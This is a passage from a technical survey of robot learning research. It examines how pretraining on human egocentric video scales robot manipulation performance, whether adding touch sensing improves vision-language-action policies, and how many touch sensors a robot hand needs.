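Zheng and colleagues report "no evidence of diminishing returns" within the range they tested. This is true only if returns are counted per tenfold increase in data. Under the formula, returns per hour do diminish, because adding one hour to a collection of D hours lowers the error by b/D. An hour added to a 20,000-hour collection lowers the error by a twentieth as much as an hour added to a 1,000-hour collection.

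Training on more human video also improved the models' performance on robots. The researchers gave each model demonstrations of five tasks on a robot with two 22-jointed hands: rolling up a shirt, separating and sorting cards, moving fruit with tongs, unscrewing a bottle cap and transferring liquid with a syringe. The average completion score, which gives partial credit, rose from 0.30 after 1,000 hours of video to 0.71 after 20,000, or about 0.32 per tenfold increase. The error on human video correlated closely with the robot's score, but any two measures that improve with more data would correlate.

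### Dyna-2 and the million-hour test

In August 2026, the startup Dyna Robotics announced Dyna-2, a world-action model pretrained on more than a million hours of egocentric video. The company's test of how the amount of human video affects robot performance is the largest so far. According to Pan and colleagues, when it increased the human video from 1,000 to one million hours and kept the later robot training the same, the mean score on 14 physical tasks rose from 20% to 53%.

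The newsletter post *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames* gives the scores in between. It also corrects the many reports that said performance rose from 20% to between 80% and 90%, which was the result for a single manufacturing task.

| Human video | Mean score on 14 tasks | Gain over the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 hours | 20% | |
| 10,000 hours | 28% | 8 points |
| 100,000 hours | 45% | 17 points |
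| 1 million hours | 53% | 8 points |

The average gain is 11 points per tenfold increase. If it continued, the score after D hours would be

53 + 11 × log₁₀(D / 1,000,000),

which gives 64% at Dyna's next target of 10 million hours. It would reach 100% only when log₁₀(D / 1,000,000) = 47/11 ≈ 4.27, or at about 19 billion hours. That is more than two million years of film, some 20 times Goldberg's 100,000 years.

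That number is unreliable as a forecast because the gains between rows are uneven, and the result depends heavily on which gain continues. At 17 points per tenfold increase, the line reaches 100% at about 580 million hours, while at 8 points it takes about 750 billion. A score capped at 100% also can't follow a straight line indefinitely, and it usually flattens as the remaining failures become harder to fix.

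The average also hides sudden changes in individual tasks. According to the newsletter, the robot never opened a lockbox with a key after up to 100,000 hours of human video, but succeeded 90% of the time after a million. If the lockbox was one of the 14 tasks and Dyna scored it the same way, it accounted for about 6.4 points (90/14) of the average's last 8-point gain. The other 13 tasks would then have gained less than two points each on average from the additional 900,000 hours. When tasks improve suddenly at different amounts of video, their average can seem to follow a smooth law even if no single task does.

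Dyna kept the robot training fixed to isolate the effect of the video. A company that wants a working product would also add robot demonstrations, corrections and practice wherever the robot fails. The straight line therefore shows the effect of adding human video alone, not how much human video a reliable robot needs.

### Human video against robot recordings, hour for hour

In *HumanScale*, Ma, Bi and colleagues (2026) tested whether an hour of human video is worth less than an hour of robot data. They pretrained the same world-action model on either human or robot recordings, with 100 to 5,000 hours of each. They then trained every version on 1,500 robot demonstrations of 15 tasks and measured how well it predicted a robot's actions in recordings it had not seen.

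On the 15 familiar tasks, 5,000 hours of pretraining led to nearly the same error with human video (0.0067) as with robot data (0.0071). On 25 unfamiliar tasks, the error was clearly lower with human video (0.0204) than with robot data (0.0254). More human video kept reducing the error on these tasks, while more robot data did not consistently help.

The paper's abstract makes the comparison sound stronger. It reports that the model pretrained on human video had success rates 52.5 and 90 percentage points higher on a physical robot, with "the same amount of pretraining data." But those trials compared the model with a video generator that had not been pretrained on robot or human data. The model pretrained on human video succeeded in 92.5% of trials with familiar objects and 90% with new ones, while the generator succeeded in 40% and 0%. The study did not test the robot-pretrained model on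 a physical robot.

*Open-HumanWAM*, from an overlapping group of researchers, partly fills the gap by measuring task completion on 50 simulated two-armed tasks. After pretraining on 5,000 hours of data and 50 demonstrations per task, the human-pretrained model succeeded in 52.3% of trials with unfamiliar backgrounds, and the robot-pretrained model in 45.6%. When lighting, clutter and table height also changed, the rates were 27.6% and 22.4%. Pretraining on 1,000 hours of human video led to higher success rates than 5,000 hours of robot data in every condition. With only 100 hours of pretraining data, however, the robot-pretrained model did slightly better in changed conditions.

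This result contradicts the assumption behind Levine's spork comparison that robot data is better and everything else is a compromise. But it doesn't settle the question, because the human and robot collections differed in more than who performed the task. In *HumanScale*, 100 hours of human video contained about 45,000 separate movement sequences, while 100 hours of robot data contained about 8,000, because teleoperated robots move slowly and often wait. The human video also showed many more places and objects. A robot collection with equally varied scenes might do as well per sequence, but nobody has one at a comparable price.

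Variety matters within human video too. In *Open-HumanWAM*, success rose faster when the collection grew by adding new tasks and places than when it grew by adding more recordings of the same ones, particularly in changed conditions. Amirian, Sprecher and colleagues (2026), in *HubEgo-100K*, cite similar findings for robot data, where policies kept improving with more environments and objects but soon stopped benefiting from additional demonstrations in each environment. The scaling laws count only hours, so they don't account for variety.

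### Gains in changed conditions

Human video helps most when the robot's surroundings differ from those in its own demonstrations. In *Open-HumanWAM*'s first set of simulated tests, each tenfold increase in human video between 100 and 10,000 hours raised the success rate by about 4 percentage points in the original scene, 16 when backgrounds changed, and 10 when everything changed. A stronger version of the model, tested with up to 50,000 hours of human video, gained almost nothing in the original scene, where it succeeded about 88% of the time even without human video. With unfamiliar backgrounds, its success rate rose from 29% without human video to 73%.

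The researchers then tested a physical two-armed robot on stacking paper cups, folding towels, putting things in a drawer and tidying a desk. They trained it on 50 demonstrations of each task, with and without first pretraining on the 50,000 hours of human video. In the original conditions, human video raised the success rate from 57.5% to 87.5%. When they changed the tablecloth, the lighting or both, the robot succeeded in 1 of 40 trials (2.5%) without human video and 27 of 40 (67.5%) with it.

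The second robot had evidently learned to recognize towels and cups against backgrounds it had not seen in its demonstrations, and human video contains plenty of this kind of knowledge. Human video therefore seems able to largely fix the problem Holson warned about, that a different table or different lighting can defeat a trained robot. But a different tablecloth does not change how hard the robot must grip a towel, so these trials provide no evidence about whether human video can also supply missing knowledge of force.

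### The robot data each study still used

Headlines about robots trained "without robot data" usually refer to pretraining alone. The table separates the two stages.

| Study | Human video, hours | Robot recordings before the test tasks | Robot demonstrations of the test tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues, scaling test | 1,000 to 20,000 | None | Mostly 100 per task |
| Zheng and colleagues, full method | 20,854 | 4 hours | Mostly 100 per task; 1 in a separate test |
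| *HumanScale* | 100 to 5,000 | None | 100 per task for 15 tasks |
| Dyna-2 | 1,000 to 1 million | None | The same for every version; about 10 minutes for a two-handed bottle-cap task |
| *Open-HumanWAM*, human pretraining | 100 to 50,000 | None | 50 per task |
| *Open-HumanWAM*, mixed pretraining | Up to 45,938 | 14,618 hours | None |
| *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* | Up to 7,831 | 346 hours | The same for every version |

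The amount of robot data needed can be very small. *EgoScale*'s full method includes a stage called mid-training between pretraining and the final task. For this stage, people and a teleoperated robot performed the same 344 tabletop tasks in matching scenes, with about 30 repetitions of each task by people and 5 by the robot. The cameras had the same positions and settings, and the gloves and trackers that recorded the people's hands were also used to control the robot's. This produced 50 hours of human data and 4 hours of robot data. Because the two datasets differ mainly in whose hand is moving, the model can learn how a familiar human movement corresponds to a robot command.

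After this stage, the robot could learn a new task from a single robot demonstration and 100 human ones. It succeeded 88% of the time at folding shirts and 55% at unscrewing water bottles, for which it had one robot demonstration for each of three bottles. Models trained without the large human collection failed, as did models trained without the matched data. The new tasks shared movements with the 344 earlier ones, which included other kinds of folding, so the robot was recombining known movements more than inventing new ones.

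The matched data also had to include some from the target robot. When the researchers moved to a smaller humanoid with three-fingered hands, quite unlike a person's, they added recordings from that robot to the mid-training. Pretraining on human video then raised success on two tasks by more than 30 points.

More human video can reduce the number of demonstrations a robot needs for each task. In *Open-HumanWAM*'s simulated tests with unfamiliar backgrounds, a model with 5,000 hours of human video and 5 demonstrations per task beat a model with no human video and 50 demonstrations per task. In *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6*, the model succeeded 40% of the time with a quarter of the task demonstrations, outperforming π0.5 with all of them. For a company that has to teach robots many jobs, a reduction of this size may matter more than a higher score on any one job.

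### Too much human data

Two earlier systems, EgoMimic and DexWild, each trained one policy on human and robot demonstrations together. DexWild's policy got worse when there was too much human data relative to robot data, probably because a model trained almost entirely on examples of people gets little practice at producing movements that suit the robot.

In a more recent test, *Open-HumanWAM* trained its mixed model on 14,618 hours of robot data and up to 45,938 hours of human video. The model then attempted 20 tasks on a physical robot without any demonstrations of them, given a picture of each finished task as the goal. Adding the human video raised the average success rate from 20.0% to 30.5%. On the ten harder tasks, the rate rose from 8% to 18% with the first 15,901 hours of video, but only to 19% with the remaining 30,000 or so.

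The researchers suspected that the human video was crowding out the robot data, since it made up about three quarters of the training examples. They trained another version with equal numbers of human and robot examples in every step. Success rose from 19% to 27% on the hard tasks but fell from 42% to 31% on the easy ones, so the overall average fell to 29%. The best mixture seems to depend on the task, and a developer can't keep adding human video to a fixed robot collection and expect every skill to improve.

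Physical Intelligence's 2025 report *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in VLAs* found, according to Zheng and colleagues' summary, that pretraining on a large and varied collection of data from different robots can enable a model to learn from people. This goes against Levine's prediction that more capable models would separate human from robot data and transfer less between them, but it supports his view that robot data has to come first or be plentiful. *EgoScale* suggests that a few hours of carefully matched recordings could provide the same benefit without a large robot collection. Directly comparing the two methods on the same robot would show whether matched recordings can fully replace varied robot data.

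### Figure's and Tesla's programs

Figure and Tesla, whose filming of people prompted Brooks's essay, have given less evidence of what the video contributes. In September 2025, Figure announced Project Go-Big, a plan to film everyday activity in homes belonging to the property company Brookfield. The company showed a robot walking through cluttered rooms in response to spoken requests, and said the robot had learned this from human video alone. A robot navigating a room tries not to touch anything, so the demonstration has little bearing on dexterity. Figure's later Helix 02 model has touch sensors in its hands, which suggests the company does not expect cameras to be enough.

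Business Insider reported in August 2025 that Tesla was shifting data collection for its Optimus humanoid from motion-capture suits and teleoperation to filming workers with cameras mounted on helmets and backpacks. The report shows that Tesla expected this approach to work, but not whether it did. It gives no success rates for robots trained with different amounts of video, which the scaling studies measure.

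### Tasks that depend on force

Several tasks in these studies are contact-rich. In *EgoScale*, the robot has to rub one card off a tightly stacked deck, turn a bottle cap and work a syringe. It has cameras and joint readings but no touch sensors. *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* also handled eggs and cards without touch sensing. These results suggest that robots can learn some delicate skills without touch sensors.

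But they do not show that the skill came from human video. In both studies, the robot also learned from demonstrations by operators who chose how far to close its fingers on those same kinds of objects. The video may have taught it how to approach a bottle and which way to turn the cap, while the demonstrations taught it how hard to grip. Another *EgoScale* experiment shows that pretraining on tracked finger movements helps a robot form a firm grasp, at least when robot demonstrations follow. A robot whose model was pretrained only on wrist movements often held tools too weakly or closed its hand too early, even though it received the same demonstrations afterwards.

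*Open-HumanWAM*'s 20 tasks allow a rough check, because the robot received no demonstrations of them. Four depend heavily on pressing or gripping with the right force: compressing a sponge, clicking a ballpoint pen, placing an egg in a bowl and plugging a cable into a power strip. The table compares these four with the other 16. The researchers did not group the tasks this way.

| Task | Robot data only | With 45,938 hours of human video |
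|---|---|---|
| Compress a sponge | 60% | 70% |
| Click a pen | 50% | 50% |
| Place an egg in a bowl | 30% | 30% |
| Plug in a cable | 0% | 0% |
| Average of these four | 35% | 37.5% |
| Average of the other 16 | 16% | 29% |

Human video added 2.5 points on the four force-dependent tasks and 12.5 on the rest. This would make sense if video teaches robots more about where things go than about how hard to push. But each task had only ten trials, so the true gain on the four tasks could easily be as large as on the others. Plugging in a cable also requires precise alignment, so the robot may have failed to line it up before force mattered.

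A better experiment would use objects that look the same but need different forces, such as identical bottles with caps tightened by different amounts, or opaque cups holding different weights. Otherwise a robot can memorize one grip that suits the bottle in its demonstrations. Researchers would pretrain models on 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 hours of human video, then post-train each model twice on the same robot demonstrations, once with force-sensor readings and once without.

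If the camera-only robots caught up with the others as the amount of video grew, the video would be making up for the missing sensor. It would not be if the gap stayed the same, even if more video improved the robots in other ways. The experiment would need far more trials than most of these studies ran. Researchers would need about 200 trials of each robot to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 80% and 90% at the usual 5% significance level.

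## Whether adding touch improves robots trained on vision and language

In 2026, several groups tested whether touch helps by training one policy twice on the same demonstrations, once with touch readings and once without. Touch usually helped, especially where cameras could not see the contact. It did little for simple placing tasks, and in some experiments adding it made a pretrained model worse.

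### The same robot with and without touch

Yang, Tangri and colleagues at Toyota Research Institute put thin pressure-sensing pads on the inside of a two-jawed gripper for *Tactile Sensors Are an Effective Substitute for Wrist Cameras* (2026). They recorded about 200 successful demonstrations of each task, then varied the touch readings and the wrist-camera images separately. Every version of the policy also had a camera facing the scene and an egocentric one. The table gives success rates over 60 trials.

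| Task | Neither | Wrist camera | Touch | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take a marker out of an opaque bag | 22% | 50% | 82% | 72% |
| Insert a plug | 15% | 33% | 47% | 50% |
| Wipe a whiteboard | 22% | 47% | 72% | 65% |

Touch helped the robot more than a wrist camera did on all three tasks, though the difference on the plug could be due to chance. But many robots already have wrist cameras, including those Physical Intelligence used for Holson's tasks. Touch added 17 to 22 points for a robot with a wrist camera, compared with 32 to 60 points for one without.

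The bag task resembles the one Brooks used to argue that people need touch. A robot with only cameras still retrieved the marker half the time, although it did not have to tell several objects apart by feel.

The whiteboard results favor touch less than they seem to, because touch mainly helped the robot pick up the eraser, not keep the right pressure on the board. Once it had the eraser, the robot wiped the board successfully in 28 of 31 trials with a wrist camera but no touch, and in 39 of 42 with both.

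Touch helped less on tasks that were mostly visible to the cameras. The robot placed a rigid block in 15 of 25 trials both with and without touch. One exception was pushing a straw through the hole in a cup lid, where touch raised success from 43% to 65% even though the hole was in plain view. The researchers trained each version only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance variation between training runs.

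In *TacO*, Zorin, Si and colleagues (2026) tested a robot on objects that look the same but need different forces, which the human-video studies did not do. The robot had to move a can that was either empty or weighted with marbles. They repeated the test with six kinds of touch sensor, using 60 demonstrations for each sensor and 20 trials for each policy. Policies without touch tended to close the gripper to one average width, while policies with touch learned a different width for each weight. But touch raised overall success only from about 70% to 78%, probably because the average width often worked.

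Success on the cans fell from 19 of 20 trials to 16 with the most expensive sensor ($965), partly because the policy with touch ran the gripper into the table. Touch helped more when the robot had to insert a plug whose prongs it could not see. A $27 contact microphone, which picks up only vibrations, raised success on that task from 2 of 10 trials to 7.

Adding a touch sensor also changes how the finger grips. Even when the policies ignored the touch readings, robots with high-friction, compliant sensors moved the can successfully 81% of the time, compared with 63% for robots with slippery ones. A robot with touch sensors could therefore outperform one with bare fingers because of the sensors' material rather than their readings. Both of these studies avoid this problem by leaving the sensor in place and withholding its readings.

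### Which touch signal helps

Some touch sensors work by filming a soft pad from the inside as objects press into it. Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Which Physical Tactile Cues Matter for Contact-Rich Imitation Learning?*, put one on a single finger of a two-jawed gripper and derived three signals from its images:

- **Appearance** is the raw picture of the pad.
- **Geometry** is the shape of the dent, expressed as the depth and slope at each point.
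- **Sideways deformation** is how far the pad's surface has moved along itself. Software tracks dots embedded in the pad and subtracts each dot's resting position mᵢ(0) from its current position mᵢ(t).

They trained policies on the same demonstrations with one of the three signals, with all three, or with none, and tested each policy 30 times on each task.

| Signals added to the cameras | Turn and insert a test tube | Wipe a blackboard | Insert a peg | All 90 trials |
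|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | 18 | 20 | 57.8% |
| Appearance | 22 | 24 | 20 | 73.3% |
| Geometry | 20 | 19 | 21 | 66.7% |
| Sideways deformation | 22 | 23 | 22 | 74.4% |
| All three | 23 | 25 | 23 | 78.9% |

The overall gain from touch is too large to be chance, but the ranking of the signals is much less certain. Sideways deformation came first by one success in 90 trials. The raw picture also includes the dots, so a policy given only "appearance" could learn to infer sideways movement from them. On the peg task, all three signals together added only three successes in 30 trials.

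Policies that used geometry often made good first contact but then failed while turning the tube or moving across the board. Policies that used sideways deformation were worse at the initial grasp but better at controlling the contact afterwards.

The cup from the first section suggests why. It weighs 2.94 N, so each of the two fingers holds up 1.47 N, and the cup pulls sideways on each fingertip with that force however hard the fingers squeeze. The cup slips when

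T / N > μ,

where T is the sideways force on a finger, N is the squeezing force and μ is the coefficient of friction. If each finger squeezes with 5 N, the ratio is 0.29, which is safe for the dry cup (μ = 0.5) but not for the wet one (μ = 0.25). If someone doubles the cup's weight by filling it, T doubles while N can stay the same. A sensor that measures only squeezing would miss the change, and a sensor that measures sideways force would register it.

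Zorin and colleagues found a similar pattern when their robot rotated a container on a table. On one sensor, the robot succeeded in 7 of 10 trials with sideways force alone and 4 of 10 with squeezing force alone. On the other, it succeeded in 9 of 10 and 7 of 10, respectively.

How a policy combines touch with vision also matters. Qin and colleagues kept all three signals but let the policy relate the wrist image directly to the touch image, and they replaced the general image encoder for the raw touch image with one pretrained on touch. The policy then succeeded in 79 of 90 trials, up from 71. The sensor was the same, so a weak result with touch may be due to the software as much as to the value of the signal.

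### Adding touch to a pretrained model

The policies in those experiments had no robot pretraining. Adding touch to vision-language-action models, which do have it, has often made them perform worse. *T-Rex* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned π0.5 on 12 delicate tasks for a robot with two five-fingered hands. The model averaged 17% without touch and 6% with it. In *FTP-1* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the ordinary π0.5 averaged about 45% on five physical tasks, one of them scored at two stages, while a version that fed touch into the vision-language part of the model averaged 36%.

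A likely reason is that the pretrained network has never received touch readings. It has to learn to use them during fine-tuning, from perhaps 50 or 100 demonstrations, and this can disrupt what it learned earlier about images and language. A common remedy is to process touch in a separate stream, as the review *Tactile-Based Robotic Manipulation* (2026) describes.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *SimpleTouch*, used this remedy to ask whether a model needs touch during policy pretraining at all. They added touch to π0.5 using only 50 demonstrations of each task. Their method has four steps:

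1. A pretrained touch encoder called T3 converts each touch image into 197 tokens: one summary of the whole image and one for each cell of a 14 × 14 grid. The researchers freeze the encoder, so fine-tuning cannot change it.
2. A new module, the tactile expert, processes these tokens separately from images and language. The part of π0.5 that generates movements reads the module's output at every layer.
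3. In training, the module also predicts what the encoder will output at ten moments over the next 50 time steps. Training minimizes the action error plus a weighted touch-prediction error, much as it does with predicted video in world-action models.
4. When the robot is working, the policy skips the prediction and uses only the current touch reading.

The main comparison is with FTP-1, a policy that Yuan and colleagues pretrained on about 3,000 hours of recordings that include touch. "FTP without pretraining" has FTP-1's design but starts from π0.5 and learns about touch only from the task demonstrations. Each result in the table comes from 100 trials in simulation or 20 on physical robots.

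| Task | π0.5, no touch | FTP without pretraining | FTP-1 | SimpleTouch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a bottle (simulated) | 92% | 77% | 97% | 100% |
| Lift a can (simulated) | 59% | 26% | 65% | 68% |
| Pull out a key (simulated) | 36% | 30% | 48% | 62% |
| Put down a bottle (simulated) | 31% | 19% | 47% | 50% |
| Insert into a hole (simulated) | 26% | 47% | 64% | 85% |
| Insert a tube (simulated) | 34% | 72% | 79% | 100% |
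| Pick up and play a mahjong tile | 40% | Not tested | 95% | 100% |
| Wipe a board | 45% | Not tested | 65% | 85% |
| Pick up chips | 55% | Not tested | 60% | 70% |
| Insert a USB plug | 10% | Not tested | 30% | 30% |

SimpleTouch succeeded in 57 of 80 trials on the physical robot, compared with 30 for π0.5 without touch. It beat FTP-1 by only seven trials, which could be chance. Its lead over FTP-1 was larger in simulation, where it averaged 77.5% to FTP-1's 66.7%.

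Adding touch carelessly can seem useless if you look only at the average. In the second column of results, touch greatly improved both insertion tasks but made lifting worse, so the average barely changed (46.3% without touch and 45.2% with it). π0.5 could already lift well from images, and the touch input apparently interfered.

The researchers ran ablations on the four simulated tasks other than lifting, removing or changing one part at a time. The results explain much of SimpleTouch's advantage.

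| Version | Average success |
|---|---|
| No touch | 39.0% |
| Summary token only | 57.5% |
| All tokens, ordinary image encoder in place of T3 | 67.8% |
| All tokens, no prediction of future touch | 68.8% |
| All tokens, T3 not frozen | 70.5% |
| Full method | 74.3% |

In the main results, π0.5 without touch scored 31.8% on these four tasks. That is lower than the no-touch version in the ablations, mostly because it scored 34% on the tube task and the ablation version scored 64%. Touch still added 35 points over the higher baseline.

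SimpleTouch still relied on some touch pretraining, since its T3 encoder had already been trained on touch data. But an encoder pretrained on ordinary images did nearly as well overall. The largest gap was on the tube, where it scored 73% and T3 scored 100%. Some of what vision models learn can therefore transfer to touch sensors that produce images, but less of it applies to a microphone or a single pressure reading.

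SimpleTouch's policy took an average of 0.62 seconds to compute its movements. A dropped cup falls about 1.9 m in that time, so the policy's success comes more from sensing the state of the contact than from catching slips. Niu and colleagues built T-Rex to react faster by updating just the touch-dependent part of the movement, four times within each action chunk. On six tasks, removing these faster updates lowered the average score from 65% to 60%, while removing touch lowered it to 42%.

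*RLDX-1 Technical Report* (2026) describes another model that gained touch after pretraining. Its developers trained it on about 1.5 million robot recordings without touch, then added a stream for physical signals. This stream has almost no influence on the robot's movements at first, which protects the model's existing skills. On a single-armed robot with touch and torque sensors, RLDX-1 inserted a hidden plug in 33% of trials and moved an egg without cracking it in 61%, compared with 21% and 46% for π0.5.

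The same report tested a humanoid that had no touch sensors in these trials, only joint torque estimated from motor current. It scored 97% for progress in sliding a card to a table's edge, picking it up and handing it over. When pouring balls into a cup, it used the load on its arm to judge when to stop, while the two rival models never finished the task. Motor readings were more useful here than Brooks expected. But RLDX-1 also differs from its rivals in many other ways, including its memory and training data, and the developers describe the version without physical signals but give no figures for it. These results are therefore weaker evidence about touch than SimpleTouch's ablations.

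### Why touch recordings are hard to pool

Touch sensors have no common data format, whereas cameras of different brands produce grids of colored pixels. A model therefore cannot treat a value of 0.7 from one touch sensor as equivalent to 0.7 from another. Among the six sensors that Zorin and colleagues tested, one gives a single number for pressure, another gives a grid of 384 pressures, a third gives force in three directions at five points, and a fourth films its own surface at 320 × 240 pixels. The contact microphone records 44,100 vibration samples a second but no steady force.

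Readings from a single sensor also change over time. When Zorin and colleagues pressed their sensors once a minute for an hour, the resting value of the 384-point pad drifted. A liquid-metal sensor took more than a second on average to reach 90% of its full reading. Yang, Tangri and colleagues found that replacing their pads changed the resting readings, and Niu and colleagues list distortion and differences in calibration between devices among their main hardware problems. If a company changes worn fingertips every few weeks, recordings from last month may not quite match its robots' current readings.

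Yuan and colleagues nevertheless pooled recordings from 26 sources and 21 sensors to train FTP-1. They divided the hand into functional areas, such as the thumb tip, and gave each area a fixed slot in the model's input. A small encoder for each type of sensor converts its readings into tokens for those slots, and a shared network processes the tokens. To use an unfamiliar sensor, they trained a new encoder and kept the shared network. FTP-1 then averaged 47% on three tasks with two new sensors, compared with 15% for the same design without pretraining.

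The pooled recordings also contain images and movements, so FTP-1 was trained on far more manipulation data as well as more touch data. Yuan and colleagues report further ablations suggesting that the gain came from touch. *OpenTac* (2026) approaches the same problem differently, using sensors that estimate force in three directions and software that maps readings from one sensor layout to another.

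| Dataset | Hours with touch | Who performs the tasks | Sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTP-1 | about 3,000 | People and robots | 21 types |
| HumanTouch | 1,000 | People wearing gloves | One glove design |
| *TouchScale* (2026) | 500 | People | Touch with video |
| T-Rex | 100 | Teleoperated robot | Fingertip force and deformation |
| *TacMind* (2026) | over 40 | Physical and simulated demonstrations | 3 types |

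Even the largest of these is about 0.3% the size of the biggest human video collections, which contain a million hours. Web video cannot supply the missing touch data because it was filmed without recording touch.

### Touch from gloves, handheld grippers and video

People can supply touch data faster than robots if they wear the sensors. In *Spark-0*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) collected HumanTouch by having 32 people perform more than 100 tasks in gloves with 460 sensing points per hand, while cameras and trackers recorded the scene and their finger movements. The researchers discarded the readings from 140 points over the joints, where bending the glove registers as pressure. The same gloves fit the robot's hands, so human and robot recordings have the same sensor layout.

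This avoids converting data between sensors, but the data must still be converted from the human hand to the robot hand, because a robot finger with a different shape and softness will produce different readings on the same object. The glove may also dull the wearer's own sense of touch.

*TouchScale* reports that robots generally performed better when an intermediate training stage included more human touch data. Other groups build touch sensors into a handheld gripper. Chen, Lin and colleagues cite two such designs, FreeTacMan and Touch in the Wild. A developer can use the same fingertip on the handheld gripper and the robot, which removes most of the mismatch between human and robot touch data for two-jawed grippers but doesn't help with five-fingered hands.

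A cheaper idea is to estimate touch from existing video. EgoTac, from the first section, estimates force from images, and Chen, Lin and colleagues cite two newer projects, TouchAnything and TouchSight, that predict touch from egocentric video. If such a model worked well, a developer could add touch labels to a million hours of video.

Those labels would be computed from images alone, so two identical images would always get the same force estimate. The empty can and the can full of marbles would get the same label until something visible differed, such as a bending arm or a slight slip. The labels would therefore give a policy that already has the image no new information about the can in front of it. The policy could still gain general knowledge that the estimator learned from measured examples, for example that people grip eggs gently.

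During pretraining, Spark-0 learns to predict from a head-camera image where the wearer's hand is touching something. The correct locations come from contact points recorded by a glove, which software maps onto the image. The developers remove this prediction task after pretraining, and the finished model can work with or without touch sensors.

### Early or late

T-Rex is good evidence that a model can learn to use touch late in training. Niu and colleagues, including Goldberg, first trained the model on 22,889 hours of egocentric video without touch data, then on 100 hours of teleoperation with touch, and finally on about 100 demonstrations per task. The table gives average scores on six tasks, with partial credit for progress.

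| | Without the 100 hours | With the 100 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Without video pretraining | 18% | 34% |
| With video pretraining | 45% | 65% |

Each stage helped with or without the other. Human video contributed more to the model's skill, but touch still mattered, since removing the touch readings lowered the full model's score by 23 points. These results count against the view that video of hands is the wrong data, and also against the view that enough of it would be sufficient on its own.

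SimpleTouch used even less touch data late in training, but its result does not rule out a benefit from adding touch earlier. In simulation, FTP-1's pretraining raised the older design's average success from 45.2% to 66.7%. SimpleTouch reached 77.5% with a better design and without that pretraining. Nobody has reported results for SimpleTouch's design with FTP-1's pretraining, which might do better still.

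Chen, Lin and colleagues came closest to isolating the effect of touch data in pretraining. They pretrained one model on their full mixture of human, robot and simulated data, a second on the same mixture without touch, and a third on the mixture with 100 hours of touch retained. A fourth model had no pretraining. All four then received the same training on the test tasks.

| Pretraining | Simulated tasks, familiar robot, no touch | Simulated humanoid, no touch | Physical robot, with touch |
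|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7% | 58.3% | 38% |
| Touch deleted | 36.6% | 52.5% | 44% |
| 100 hours of touch | 35.1% | 59.4% | 40% |
| 1,000 hours of touch | 36.9% | 71.7% | 52% |

Including touch in pretraining helped most on a humanoid that the model had not encountered in pretraining and that had no touch sensors. The model had apparently learned from the gloves to recognize contact better by sight. It scored 19 points higher than the model pretrained without touch, but that model did worse than one with no pretraining, which the touch model beat by 13 points. On the familiar simulated robot, including touch in pretraining made almost no difference.

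The tests on the physical robot are the most relevant, because every version of it had touch during final training and in use. Adding touch earlier in training as well raised success from 22 of 50 trials to 26, a difference that could easily be chance, and raised the average score for partial progress by only one point. The experiment therefore does not show that early touch is necessary.

The evidence so far suggests that developers can get most of the known benefit of touch by adding it after pretraining on video and language. Fifty demonstrations per task were enough to usefully improve a gripper's performance, and 100 hours of data plus task demonstrations were enough for five-fingered hands. The robots were still unreliable. SimpleTouch inserted the USB plug in 6 of 20 trials, and T-Rex scored 35% on screwing in a light bulb. More touch data in pretraining might improve these results,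 but so might more practice on the tasks or better sensors.

Researchers could test whether touch data can safely be added late by extending the Spark-0 comparison. They would pretrain two models of the same design on the same recordings, one with touch data and one without, then train copies of each on 1, 10 and 100 hours of robot data that includes touch. The test tasks would need objects whose weight or slipperiness can't be judged from camera images. If the two models performed equally well as the later data increased, touch could safely be left until then. A gap that remained at 100 hours would mean that early touch data provides something later training does not. Researchers would need about 600 trials of each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as small as 44% versus 52% at the usual 5% significance level. That is 12 times as many as Chen, Lin and colleagues ran on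 their physical robot.

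## How many touch sensors a robot hand needs

Most robot hands have far fewer touch sensors than a human hand has receptors, but they may not need as many. If a few sensors supply most of the information a task requires, developers could leave out the rest, which would make hands cheaper and touch data easier to process.

It helps to count both sensing points and signals, because some sensors measure more than others. A taxel is one touch-sensing point on a robot's surface, like a pixel in an image. A touch channel is one stream of numbers from a sensor. A taxel that detects only whether there is contact supplies one channel, while one that measures force and torque in three directions supplies six.

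### Sixteen on-off sensors

Yin, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Rotating without Seeing*, attached 16 pressure sensors, costing about $12 each, to the palm, finger segments and fingertips of a four-fingered Allegro hand. The sensors can measure how hard something presses, but software reduced each reading to 1 (contact) or 0 (no contact). The policy had to keep turning an object in the palm without dropping it. It had no camera and received only these signals, the hand's joint positions and its own recent commands.

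The researchers trained the policy by reinforcement learning in simulation, then ran it on the physical hand without further training. They tested it on ten objects, in trials of up to 30 seconds. Five of the objects, including a tomato and a rubber duck, had not appeared in training. The table gives the average over all ten.

| What the policy received | Full turns in 30 seconds |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the hand replayed movements from simulation) | 0.6 |
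| Joint readings | 0.3 |
| Joint readings and continuous pressure readings | 1.5 |
| Joint readings and on-off contact | 3.0 |

Sixteen on-off signals can form 2¹⁶ = 65,536 patterns, and the pattern changes as the object moves. The palm sensors show roughly where the object is, and the fingertip sensors show whether a finger is pushing it. With all 16 sensors, the hand rotated a block 4.9 turns on average. It managed less than half a turn when the researchers trained policies without the fingertip sensors or without the palm sensors.

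On-off signals probably work better than continuous ones because they transfer better from simulation. A simulator's forces rarely match the readings of a cheap pressure sensor, but a developer can adjust one threshold until the simulated and physical sensors switch on at about the same moment. Training a policy on physical recordings would avoid this mismatch, so measurements of how hard each sensor is pressed might still improve that policy.

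*No Eyes, No Problem* (Deshmukh, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 on-off touch signals on a harder task. A control policy, again trained only in simulation and working without a camera, had to roll two Baoding balls around each other in a Shadow hand's palm. In ten trials, it averaged 34.75 full rotations before dropping a ball. With the touch signals switched off, the same policy averaged 5.0. A separate policy that had never received touch averaged 4.4, so the drop was not just due to removing an input the first policy expected. However, the separate policy's training also left out some of the variations that prepared the main policy for real hardware, so the comparison is imperfect.

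Without touch, the fingers kept repeating the movement they had learned, but the balls swapped places in only 58% of cycles, compared with 90% with touch. When a ball was out of position, the policy with touch changed its movement until the ball was back in place. This resembles Brooks's account of human skill, in which a person follows a plan and uses touch to adjust it.

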